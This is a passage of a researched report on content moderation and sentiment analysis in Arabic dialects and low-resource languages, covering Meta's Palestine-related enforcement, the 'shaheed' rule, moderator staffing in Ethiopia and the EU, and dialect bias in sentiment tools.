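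BSR found no sign that Meta or its employees had intentionally favoured or harmed any group. It did find several instances of unintentional bias, by which it meant rules and practices that look neutral, or exist for legal reasons, but affect some people more than others.

### Dialect errors and counter-terrorism rules

BSR suggested that dialect may have contributed to over-enforcement in two ways. Meta's Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect they were written in. BSR argued that the higher error rate was likely because Palestinian Arabic is less common than other dialects and because reviewers who didn't know it well enough had probably mislabelled some of the training data. Hebrew, by contrast, is more standardised, and most of its reviewers would understand both the language and the context.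 Both explanations are reasonable, but BSR presented them as possible causes for Meta to investigate and did not publish a test of either.

Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals affected Palestinians for reasons largely unrelated to language technology. In 2021 the policy banned praise of groups and people on Meta's list, and violations brought especially heavy penalties. The list draws on US government designations, which focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company had combined American, European and British lists, and attributed the bias in Meta's list to those sources.

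Hamas is on the list and was also the government in Gaza. The policy made no exception for praising what a listed group did as a government, so Palestinians could break the rules by making the kind of political comments that Israelis could make freely about their own leaders. A classifier that made no language errors in Palestinian Arabic would still have flagged those comments.

| Possible cause of unequal treatment | Evidence from May 2021 | Would better dialect technology help? |
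|---|---|---|
| Classifiers misread the dialect | BSR thought it likely but published no test | Yes |
| Posts go to the wrong reviewers | BSR thought it possible | Yes, if software identifies the dialect correctly |
| Only one language has a classifier | Arabic had one and Hebrew did not | No, since Hebrew needed its own |
| The rules on listed groups | Hamas was both a listed group and a government | No |
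| Careless additions to block lists | #AlAqsa | No |

BSR did not estimate how much each cause contributed, and several could affect the same post. For example, a reviewer may decide that removal is safer if they are unsure of the dialect, see the name of a listed group and know that the company treats such cases as severe.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta's moderation of the Arabic word *shaheed* combined a rule with a mistranslation. The word is often translated into English as "martyr". Until 2024, Meta removed any post that used it for a person on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word always expressed praise. Meta did not apply its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, and it issued a severe strike for each violation.

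Meta told the Oversight Board that the word "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta began reconsidering its rule on the word in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement, and in 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The Board's *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) explains that people also use the word for victims of violence, soldiers and those who die in accidents or natural disasters. It is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed it. Under the rule, Meta would remove a complaint about potholes if the road was named after a person it had designated as dangerous and the name included the title "shaheed".

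The Board distinguished two kinds of over-enforcement. Some posts broke the rule as written but praised nobody, like the complaint about the road. Moderators or software mistakenly removed other posts that used the word for people who were not on the list. An ordinary accuracy test would count only the second kind as errors, because it would measure Meta's classifier against Meta's own rule, under which removing the road complaint was correct. Publishing error rates is therefore not enough if the rule is based on a misunderstanding of the language.

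After the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed group or person. The reviewers could see only posts that Meta had not removed, so the figure probably understates how often people use the word to praise Hamas, but the review is still good evidence that people commonly use it to mourn.

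Most of the Board wanted Meta to end the blanket ban. Under their proposal, Meta would remove a post that called a listed person "shaheed" only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta lists as a violent event. News reports and neutral discussion would remain exempt.

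A minority disagreed. Some members thought the ban was justified by the serious danger that terrorist organisations, which use the word to glorify killers, may recruit more people by doing so. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to be cautious. The Board had found no research showing that the word caused violence, though individual cases linked a wish for martyrdom with violent acts. This lack of research doesn't show that the danger is small, but Meta accepted that it was removing speech that posed no risk. The majority's proposal would still remove the clearest cases of glorification, so it seems the better compromise.

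Meta tested the proposal on a sample of real posts and agreed to it in July 2024. According to *Expanding free expression*, the Board's data team later found that daily posts containing the word had increased by 19.5% among those with over 50,000 views. The increase is consistent with Meta removing fewer posts, although news events could account for part of it. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, complained that Meta's response was vague about thresholds and that the company still refused to publish its list of dangerous organisations or its banned phrases.

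### 448 deleted posts

Outside researchers rarely see posts that a platform has deleted, so for *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected them from users. On 23 May 2021, one of the researchers, who had about 10,000 Facebook followers, posted a form asking Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had removed and that had led to restrictions on their accounts. They received 588 responses and kept the 448 that included the full text or enough detail. About 82% concerned the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

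They then hired 106 Arab annotators through a crowdworking site, so that ten people judged each post. The annotators read an Arabic summary of Facebook's rules but did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that it had removed them. To stay in the study, they had to judge at least 80% of a set of obvious test posts correctly.

| Result | Breaks Facebook's rules | Should come down, in the annotator's own opinion |
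|---|---|---|
| Share of all judgements that said yes | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Posts with at least seven "yes" votes | 33% | 16% |
| Posts with at least seven "no" votes | 53% | 62% |
| Posts with ten "no" votes | 28% | 35% |

The annotators agreed moderately about the rules (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52) and less about their own opinions (0.37). Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Even people from the same region who had read the same rules often reached different conclusions.

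The topics of the posts help explain why Facebook and the annotators disagreed. Annotators mostly agreed that posts insulting Jews, Indians or Arab atheists broke the rules. Posts supporting Palestinians or what the researchers call the Palestinian resistance, which includes Hamas, made up 41% of the collection, and annotators usually saw nothing wrong with them. One such post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Annotators tended to see this as an ordinary prayer for the dead, while Facebook may have seen it as praise for a listed person.

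Many of the disagreements therefore seem to be about the counter-terrorism policy more than the Arabic language. The annotators' summary banned support for terrorists, but it did not include Meta's list or its detailed guidance. A few removals look more like language errors. One deleted post said that an ignorant Muslim woman means an ignorant nation and urged people to seek knowledge. Magdy and colleagues suggest that software misread this call for women's education as an attack on women. The study did not compare dialects, so it cannot show whether Facebook made more errors in some than in others.

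About 55% of the removals led to a temporary ban on posting or commenting, 21% to a month without advertising or live video, and 9% to the suspension of the whole account. Users appealed in about two-thirds of cases (roughly 300) and succeeded in 16. If the annotators were even roughly right about the rules, the appeals process failed to correct many mistakes.

These percentages do not estimate how often Facebook makes mistakes in Arabic. People who felt wronged were more likely to take part, and 93% of them called Facebook "highly biased". Egyptians supplied 44% of the posts and people in Palestine only 4%. The researchers had no deleted posts from the Israeli side and no annotators from outside the Arab world, so they could not tell whether Arabs in particular disagree with Facebook's decisions or whether most users would. Human Rights Watch collected more recent complaints and in December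 2023 accused Meta of censoring pro-Palestinian content.

### Users and moderators in the Maghreb

In April and May 2024, Elswah surveyed 111 internet users in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria for a Center for Democracy & Technology study, and held five focus groups with more than 25 people. She also interviewed six Arabic moderators, six current or former employees of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter (now X), and two digital-rights advocates.

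About 41% of those surveyed said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, and 58% did not trust social media companies with their content. Nearly three-quarters had reported someone else's post, and about half of those who had were dissatisfied with the response. So people in the Maghreb complain about under-enforcement as well as over-enforcement. Some organise campaigns to report an account many times, because a single report about harassment gets no result.

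The survey is too small for precise estimates. The 41% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if the sample had been random, and most participants were women aged 25 to 35. Participants also reported what they believed had happened to their posts, and they may have been wrong. A Moroccan content creator said that about 20,000 people usually watched their Instagram stories, but barely 1,000 did when the stories mentioned Palestine. The platform may have hidden those stories or recommended them less often, or followers may have skipped them.

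Platforms have ways to hide posts. A TikTok moderator described a "hard to find" label that keeps a video out of search results. Several content creators noticed that Instagram immediately hid comments containing *Allahu akbar* ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company thought this could happen when nobody on the team training the model knows the culture well enough to object.

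Some users change their spelling or avoid certain words to get past the filters. This can keep both harmless political speech and abuse from being removed. The altered spellings also make dialects, whose spelling is already irregular, even harder for classifiers to learn.

The moderators gave the most direct evidence about dialect. At both Meta and TikTok, they received posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. Contractors tested new recruits on Arabic dialects after about a month of training, but this cannot make a Tunisian fluent in Iraqi Arabic. One moderator said most mistakes came from not understanding the language. Six moderators are too few to establish how common these mistakes are, but their accounts support BSR's suspicion that misrouting was a problem and suggest that it extended beyond Meta.

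### Regional and global rules

According to Elswah's interviews, Meta, YouTube and X mostly apply the same rules everywhere, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. TikTok used to divide the Arab world into three areas: Egypt and the Levant; Sudan, Yemen and the Gulf; and the Maghreb. It later merged the first two. Each area had its own list of slurs and its own cultural rules. Showing a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable in the Gulf area, for example, but acceptable in the other two.

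| | Meta | TikTok | YouTube and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mostly global | Partly regional | Mostly global |
| Lists of slurs | By country | By region | No details from the interviews |
| Dialects assigned to moderators, by their own account | Any Arabic dialect | Any Arabic dialect | No details from the interviews |

Global rules are simpler to administer, and some interviewees said such rules make it harder for governments to dictate what platforms remove. But global rules tend to follow US and European law, as Meta's list of dangerous organisations does. Regional rules can take account of local meanings, but they can also impose the most conservative local norms on everyone in the region. TikTok's moderators found the regional differences confusing, and some experienced moderators wrote their own guide to the rules for new colleagues.

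Participants in Elswah's focus groups and interviews tended to trust TikTok more than Meta to let them express their views freely. Their trust doesn't show that TikTok makes fewer mistakes in their dialects, and TikTok's regional rules still depended on moderators who might not understand the videos they reviewed. The interviews contain too little about Arabic on YouTube and X to rank those platforms.

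### Meta's dialect routing

BSR made 21 recommendations, including that Meta improve how it routes Arabic posts by dialect and assess whether to build a dialect-specific classifier. Meta (2022) replied that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and now required internal experts to approve additions to block lists. It was still studying how to route posts by dialect.

A year later, Meta (2023) reported that it had reviewed two years of data and concluded that routing high-severity Arabic content by dialect would make its moderation more precise. It also decided to add software that recognises Arabic dialects. This software helps Meta choose a reviewer, but it does not detect hostile speech in, say, Palestinian Arabic, so it does not by itself make the first automatic decision more accurate.

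Meta also reduced some penalties. For ordinary violations, it began restricting Facebook users' ability to post at the seventh strike instead of the second. Meta (2024) reported that it had replaced the ban on "praise" of listed groups with a narrower ban on "glorification", and that it now removed unclear references to listed events or ideologies without a strike. These changes could help Arabic speakers even if Meta's classifiers misclassify posts in dialect as often as before, because each error penalizes the user less.

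Meta began routing posts to moderators by dialect in November 2024. According to its final update in December 2025 (Meta, 2025), the system detects a post's dialect and gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it. It also adjusts to sudden changes in demand, which would have been useful in May 2021.

The system should help with the problem that moderators described to Elswah, but many short posts contain no word that clearly belongs to one dialect, so the software will sometimes send them to the wrong reviewer. Routing also doesn't directly help with posts that a classifier removes without human review, though it could improve those decisions later if reviewers who know the dialect give Meta better labels for retraining the classifier.

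Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. One, on reporting governments' requests to remove posts, is still in progress, and Meta is taking no further action on the other four. The 16 include four that Meta had met by September 2022. Meta also marks a recommendation as complete once it has carried out its own commitment, even if it committed to only part of what BSR asked for.

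One recommendation that Meta abandoned was to track hate by target, for example by measuring antisemitic, Islamophobic and anti-Arab content separately. Meta said it lacked the resources and had to prioritise wider policy changes. Without such figures, neither Meta nor anyone else can easily tell whether a crisis has led to more hatred of a particular group, or whether moderators are missing more of it. Meta also dropped its plan to give more specific explanations for some removals under its policy on dangerous organisations.

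None of the four documents gives an error rate for any Arabic dialect, before or after routing began. In the final update, Meta says only that it expects more accurate enforcement and fewer errors. It told BSR in 2022 that it already had a "robust accuracy program" for Arabic, so it presumably has internal figures. The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked for error rates by language, and its opinion on "shaheed" called for comparable results on classifiers across languages or regions. Meta replied that it did not intend to collect and share such data, citing limitations it did not specify.

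Civil-society groups responded differently to the progress. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital-rights organisation, welcomed the Hebrew classifier and the planned changes to the policy on dangerous organisations, but demanded that Meta carry out every recommendation. *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, was harsher. Written after the 2024 update but before the final one, it said that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and left up too much inflammatory speech in Hebrew. Both complaints could be true even if dialect routing works well, since the first may result from policy and the second concerns Hebrew.

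By August 2026 Meta had announced another change to its moderation system: it was deploying "advanced AI systems" for user support and content enforcement, according to its list of replies to the Oversight Board. If these are large language models, they may handle dialects better than older classifiers. But in Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, the strongest such model caught more sexist comments than the encoders and also wrongly flagged more religious advice. A similar shift in errors on Facebook would reduce under-enforcement and increase over-enforcement, and users would have trouble noticing it without separate error rates for each dialect.

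## Moderation in Kiswahili, Tamil, Quechua and languages of conflict zones

Arabic at least has its own classifier on Facebook and, since 2024, reviewers chosen by dialect. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) examines whether the problems with moderating Arabic recur in other languages. It compares the Center for Democracy & Technology's study of Maghrebi Arabic with the organisation's studies of Kiswahili in Kenya and Tanzania, Tamil in India and Sri Lanka, and Quechua in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. Researchers class all three languages as low-resource, although Kiswahili and Tamil have about 80 million speakers each. Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages, has about 10 million.

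During the 18-month project, the researchers interviewed users, moderators and company staff, held roundtables with people who build language technology, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. Local organisations introduced them to many of the interviewees, which helped them reach communities that companies rarely consult. However, neither the interviews nor the survey represents speakers in general.

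### Removed posts and ignored abuse

| Language | People surveyed | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | 50% |

The difference between Tamil and Kiswahili is too large to be due to chance alone, but it may reflect what people post as much as how platforms treat their language. Many Tamil users said they lost posts that mentioned politicians or parties, and platforms might have removed the same posts if they had been written in English.

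The Quechua figure is even harder to interpret, because the survey asked about people's content in any language and many Quechua speakers also write in Spanish. Several interviewees said that platforms hardly moderated Quechua. Some chose Quechua for content they expected a platform to remove in Spanish. They also said they received more harassment when they wrote in Quechua. Weak moderation therefore gives speakers more freedom to post but less protection from abuse. Hebrew speakers similarly saw more abuse left online in 2021, when Meta had no Hebrew classifier.

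Kiswahili speakers said they had the fewest removals and got the best results when they reported other people's posts. Kiswahili is also one of the few African languages that human moderators cover, according to Elswah's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024). But few removals can mean that a platform misses harmful posts. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook with adverts containing hate speech, and ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* reports that Facebook's systems failed to detect it in either Kiswahili or English. The failure in English suggests that a shortage of Kiswahili data was not the only problem.

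### Global, local and multi-country rules

Meta, X and YouTube mostly use what Elswah and colleagues call a *global* approach, with one set of rules for everyone. This approach has the practical advantages that came up in the Maghreb study, and company staff said it also treats users equally.

A moderation policy works less well for people whose insults and conflicts its writers did not have in mind. Former Quechua moderators worked from rules that a company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the listed offensive terms were irrelevant in Quechua, while harmful Quechua posts stayed up because their words had no Spanish equivalent and the written rules did not cover them.

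Tamil users similarly complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies don't list caste as a protected characteristic. But Meta's hate-speech policy has named caste for years, so on Facebook the problem would have to be enforcement. Users also reported that well-known caste slurs stayed up even where they appeared to break the rules.

TikTok and some Indian companies take a *local* approach, adapting certain rules to a region or country. TikTok let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos by Tanzanians. This seems a reasonable way to deal with differing customs. But because many people in South India revere the philosopher Periyar, one Indian company banned criticism of him in Tamil while allowing it in other Indian languages. Tamil speakers who disagree with Periyar would have to say so in another language. Like TikTok's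 rules on women's clothing in the Gulf, the ban protects a majority's feelings by restricting what dissenters can post.

The third approach, which the researchers call *one language, multi-country*, came up only in the Kiswahili study. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, judges each post by the laws, customs and usage of the country it comes from, and relies mainly on human moderators who know that country. TikTok also had separate rules for Kenya and Tanzania, so the two platforms differ mainly in who applies the rules.

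JamiiForums has about three million users, and it is unclear whether a platform a thousand times larger could work this way. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied, but they give no error rates. The approach also shares a weakness with local rules, because a site that follows national law will have to remove criticism of the government wherever the law forbids it.

### Reviewers who don't know the variety

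Like the Maghrebi moderators, moderators of the other languages complained about reviewing dialects they did not speak. In East Africa, contractors mostly hire people from the country where they have an office, to avoid arranging visas, so Kenyans review most Kiswahili posts although Tanzania has more speakers. Kiswahili moderators must also pass an English test and spend part of their time reviewing English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada.

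Some large companies expect a few moderators to cover every variety of Quechua, although some varieties differ greatly and speakers of the same variety often spell words differently. One company hired its first moderators who speak an Indigenous language only a few years ago.

Some reviewers never see the original post. Moderators in the Tamil study received machine translations into English and were not told the original language. A company representative said their company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, which surprised many of the linguists and developers the researchers consulted. Translation can change how offensive a post seems. In a survey reported in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people who read posts in English translation judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the original Mandarin. Translations from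 Tamil and Quechua are probably less reliable than those from Mandarin, because developers have far more Mandarin text.

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In a shift with seven hours of actual work, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item.

The same causes of scarce data also appear in these languages. Tamil is diglossic, like Arabic, and much of its training text comes from government documents and classical literature, while people online write colloquial Tamil, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. Young Kiswahili speakers use Sheng, a fast-changing variety whose new words are missing from older datasets. Researchers have built better datasets and lists of slurs for several of these languages, but say few companies use them.

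### Myanmar

Elswah and colleagues write that moderation failures have led to violence in Myanmar and in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia. They do not test this causal claim in their study, and it is much stronger than the claim that platforms left dangerous posts online.

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. There is good evidence that Facebook was unprepared to moderate Burmese, the country's main language. According to a Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. In August 2018, Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on the site that attacked Rohingya or other Muslims. Facebook's translation tool translated one call to kill Muslims as a remark about a rainbow.

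Part of the difficulty was technical, because many phones in Myanmar stored Burmese text in Zawgyi, a non-standard format that was harder for software to process. But Facebook improved quickly once it invested in the language. In November 2018 it reported having 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It said its systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. These percentages exclude hate speech that nobody found, so they do not show how much Facebook still missed.

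In 2018, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hate and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how far the posts had led to violence, and called for an independent investigation of that question. Facebook agreed that year that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite offline violence. That admission does not establish how many attacks better moderation would have prevented.

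Facebook's recommendation system is also alleged to have actively spread the posts. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world*, a Guardian article from August 2026, still describes this as an allegation. Proving it would require Facebook's records of how many people saw the posts because Facebook recommended them.

### Ethiopia

War broke out in Tigray in November 2020 and lasted two years. In October 2021, Facebook posts falsely accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of supporting Tigrayan militants. The posts gave his home address, and one urged readers to drink his blood. His son Abrham Meareg told the *Byline Times* that he repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's website. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Goldberg (2026) reports the son's account that Facebook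 replied eight days later that the posts violated its rules (*Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*).

If Facebook sent that message, it had by its own judgement left rule-breaking posts online after repeated warnings. Linking the posts to the killing requires more evidence. Abrham Meareg says the killers quoted what they had read on Facebook, which would be important evidence if a court accepts it. Even so, they might have found the professor without the posts, in a city where many people knew him and during a war with widespread ethnic hatred. The claim that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts needs separate evidence about how they spread.

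Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia at the time, who together spoke three of the country's 86 languages, according to Martha Dark, co-director of Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the son's lawsuit. If 10 million Ethiopians used Facebook, that was about one moderator for every 400,000 users. Meta announced in November 2021 that its software could detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo.

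Meta says it employs people with local knowledge and keeps getting better at finding violating posts in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also says it treats Ethiopia as a high priority even though less than 10% of the population uses Facebook. Even a small share of users can do a lot of damage if they publish someone's address. If the posts about the professor were in Amharic, the main language of Bahir Dar, they were in one of the languages Meta covered best.

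Some of the criticism concerns Meta's priorities. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article that draws on leaked documents, Gathimba (2026) argues that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts because removals could have reduced engagement. Ethiopian organisations in Meta's *trusted partner* programme, which lets selected groups report dangerous posts directly, could read the posts and explain them to the company, but they also complained of complacency. One recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

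### The lawsuit in Kenya

In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. Tekle, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty International, had faced threats on Facebook. The plaintiffs want Facebook to stop spreading hateful posts, employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures, and pay into a fund for victims.

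The plaintiffs sued in Kenya because Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, was reviewing posts for Facebook at the time. Meta replied that it is not registered in Kenya, that Sama stopped this work in March 2023, and that under Facebook's terms of service, disputes belong in American courts. In April 2025 the High Court rejected these arguments and allowed the case to proceed.

The ruling did not decide whether Meta caused or contributed to the killing. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), the judge sent the case to a bench of at least three judges because it raised unsettled questions, including whether a platform is liable when its automated systems amplify harmful content and whether those systems discriminate between regions. The second question would make this one of the few cases to test unequal moderation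 as a violation of constitutional rights.

Meta denies legal and moral liability, as Tech Policy Press' *How Lawsuits in Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable* notes, and has appealed against the ruling on jurisdiction. Goldberg reported in mid-October 2026 that the Court of Appeal had not yet decided. Meta also opposed the claimants' request to add new evidence, and the High Court scheduled a hearing on it for 12 November. No court had heard the main claims nearly four years after the claimants sued.

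Two other lawsuits in Kenya concern the moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued over pay, working conditions and poor mental health support. Another 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal after Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue. Meta argued in these cases, too, that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and that it did not employ the moderators directly.

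### Moderators per language in Europe

Companies rarely publish how many moderators they have for each language. The main exception is in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on their moderators and the languages they know. The first reports came out in late 2023, and DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) warned that staff numbers and language skills give an incomplete account of moderation.

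A raw count of moderators says little without the amount they have to review. Tonneau and colleagues, who also produced *HateDay*, therefore combined the reports of six companies with their own estimates of how much people post in each language, in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. A language's staffing relative to English is

relative staffing = (moderators in the language / posts in the language) / (moderators in English / posts in English)

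A value of 100% means a language has as many moderators per post as English. The trade publication The Media Leader reported values of 9% for Portuguese and 7% for Spanish and Arabic on X. If X had one moderator for every 1,000 English posts, it would have one for about every 14,000 Arabic posts. Italian had 78 times as many posts as Bulgarian but about the same number of moderators.

YouTube gave most of the languages it covered more moderators per unit of content than it gave English, so low staffing outside English is a choice that some companies make. The smaller platforms had no moderators for some national languages, which left millions of EU users without anyone who could review posts in their country's language.

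Equal staffing per post would not necessarily be fair. A small language needs a few moderators to cover nights and holidays even if people rarely post in it, so Bulgarian will tend to look generously staffed. A language with more abuse needs more moderators per post. English may also have more reviewers than the reports list, and the gap would then be larger, if moderators hired for other languages also review English, as they do in East Africa.

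These figures mostly cover the official languages of the EU. Arabic appears because some companies chose to report it, but the figure does not distinguish between dialects. Companies do not have to report moderators for Kiswahili, Tamil, Quechua, Burmese or Amharic, which is why the best available number for Ethiopia comes from a campaign group.

The reports do not show how accurate the moderators are, either. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, but they do not have to state the language of the content. Researchers examined 439 million records from eight platforms and found that none had stated it, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Outsiders therefore cannot use the database to tell whether moderators remove a larger share of posts in one language than in another.

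### What better data would fix

Scarce data is the main cause of failures in automated moderation of Quechua, Sheng and colloquial Tamil. A company trying to build a good Quechua classifier today would lack the training text, and varied spelling would make the task harder. Hiring moderators would help only gradually, as their decisions became training data.

Kenyans review Tanzanian posts, although tens of millions of Tanzanians could do the job. Facebook had two Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015 and 99 in 2018, while the number of people who spoke Burmese hardly changed. These staffing failures follow from how much companies are willing to spend. De Gregorio and Stremlau's *Inequalities and Content Moderation* links the shortage of moderators and tools in Africa to the low profits companies expect there. Just Security's *Facebook Beware the Rest of World Is Hitting Back* reports that 87%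 of Facebook's misinformation budget went to the United States and Canada.

Other failures come from the rules, and better classifiers would not fix them. A more accurate Tamil classifier would remove more criticism of Periyar. A Quechua classifier that recognized every insult would still leave up those that the translated policy omits. In Ethiopia, the failures seem to come from both inadequate staffing and a reluctance to remove posts. Software could have found the posts about Meareg Amare sooner, but according to his son, they had already been reported to Facebook, which needed someone to read the reports.

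## Sentiment analysis of dialect and low-resource text

Companies and researchers often use *sentiment analysis*, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, to summarize what thousands of people have written. A hotel chain might run its reviews through a sentiment tool to see which branches guests are unhappy with. If the tool misclassifies reviews in Moroccan Arabic, the Casablanca branch may look better or worse than it is.

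Sentiment tools give each text a label, a score or both. Scores usually run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more positive text. *Emotion recognition* is a related task with labels such as anger and joy.

### Word lists, encoders and prompted LLMs

The simplest tools score text with a word list, adding points for words such as "excellent", subtracting points for words such as "dirty", and applying a few rules for negation. An Egyptian guest might write *ma'agabnish*, "I didn't like it". The verb means "to please", and Egyptians negate it by putting *ma* before it and *sh* after it, often writing the result as one word. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) negates the same verb with a separate word, *lam*. A tool that matches whole words against an MSA list will miss *ma'agabnish* and score it as neutral. If the tool strips prefixes and suffixes first, it may find "please" and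 score the complaint as praise. Adding the Egyptian form to the list helps only with that spelling.

A fine-tuned encoder learns from labelled reviews instead, and with enough examples it can learn that the final *sh* reverses the meaning. *ANUBHUTI* (2025), which introduces a sentiment dataset for regional varieties of Bengali, describes work by Mdhaffar and colleagues on 17,000 Tunisian Facebook comments. Their classifiers did significantly better when trained on Tunisian than on MSA or other dialects.

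The third method is to ask a large language model (LLM) for a label. An LLM was probably trained on many examples of *ma'agabnish*, so its mistakes are more likely to concern tone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Sentiment Analysis in Arabic Dialects*, Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs often labelled polite or sarcastic complaints as neutral. The models also labelled remarks that a hotel was adequate for its price as positive.

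Some phrases differ in tone between regions. *Allah ya'tik al-'afya*, "may God give you health", is a polite way to thank someone in the Levant and the Gulf. In Morocco, *'afya* means "fire", so the same phrase can sound like a curse. A short review may not contain enough information for any of the three methods to identify the intended meaning.

It is hard to say how often each of these problems occurs. *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP* (Lamsiyah and Mitkov, 2026) surveys research on explaining the decisions of software that processes Arabic. Sentiment was one of the most studied tasks, but researchers rarely tested negation, sarcasm or dialect word forms separately.

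### Paired sentences in Bengali

Researchers can test a sentiment tool for bias by comparing its scores for two sentences that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the religion of the person described. They don't have to decide the correct score for either sentence. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test 13 Bengali tools from two public software sites.

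The dataset's sentences varied gender, religion and nationality. Some named the identity, while others implied it. In "I talked to elder sister yesterday", for example, the word for "elder sister" can imply religion, since Bengali Hindus commonly use *didi* and Muslims use *apa*. Dialect vocabulary implied nationality, since Bangladeshis usually call water *pani* and Indian Bengalis call it *jol*. The dataset had more than 10,000 pairs for each of the three identities.

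| Identity | Tools that scored the first group higher | Tools that scored the second group higher | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female / male | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Hindu / Muslim | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bangladeshi / Indian | 10 | 2 | 1 |

For gender and religion, the direction of the bias depended on the tool, so two companies using different tools could draw opposite conclusions from the same reviews. A single pair of sentences does not reliably show a tool's overall bias. One tool gave the *didi* sentence 0.00003 out of 1 and the *apa* sentence 0.99, yet on average it gave Muslim sentences lower scores than Hindu ones.

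These counts show how many tools had a consistent bias but not how large it was. With thousands of pairs, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant. The nationality result combines sentences that name a country with sentences that differ in dialect, so it does not measure a dialect gap. The researchers had to train nine of the tools themselves from published code and data, which suggests that few businesses were relying on those tools.

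Das and colleagues argue that the tools revive colonial hierarchies. British rule helped make religion and nationality important divisions in Bengal, and the printing presses of that period made the dialect of West Bengal's elite the standard. But ten of the 13 tools favoured Bangladeshis, whose dialect had less prestige, so the audit is better evidence of arbitrary and inconsistent treatment than of a colonial ranking. The audit found no significant relationship between a tool's bias and its developers' gender, religion or nationality, but it had this information for only seven tools, too few to rule one out.

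### African American English and negative labels

The evidence on African American English (AAE) is more consistent. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) found that an encoder and two older sentiment tools all rated AAE as more negative than matching text in standard English. In *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025) tested four LLMs for the same bias. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 5,000 AAE tweets in standard American English, then asked the four LLMs to label both versions.

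Depending on the model, 21% to 28% of the tweets received a different sentiment label after they were rewritten from African American English (AAE) into standard English. Llama 3.1 labelled the most AAE tweets negative, 3,101 of the 5,000. When given the standard versions, it changed 601 of these to neutral or positive, but changed only 94 tweets from neutral to negative.

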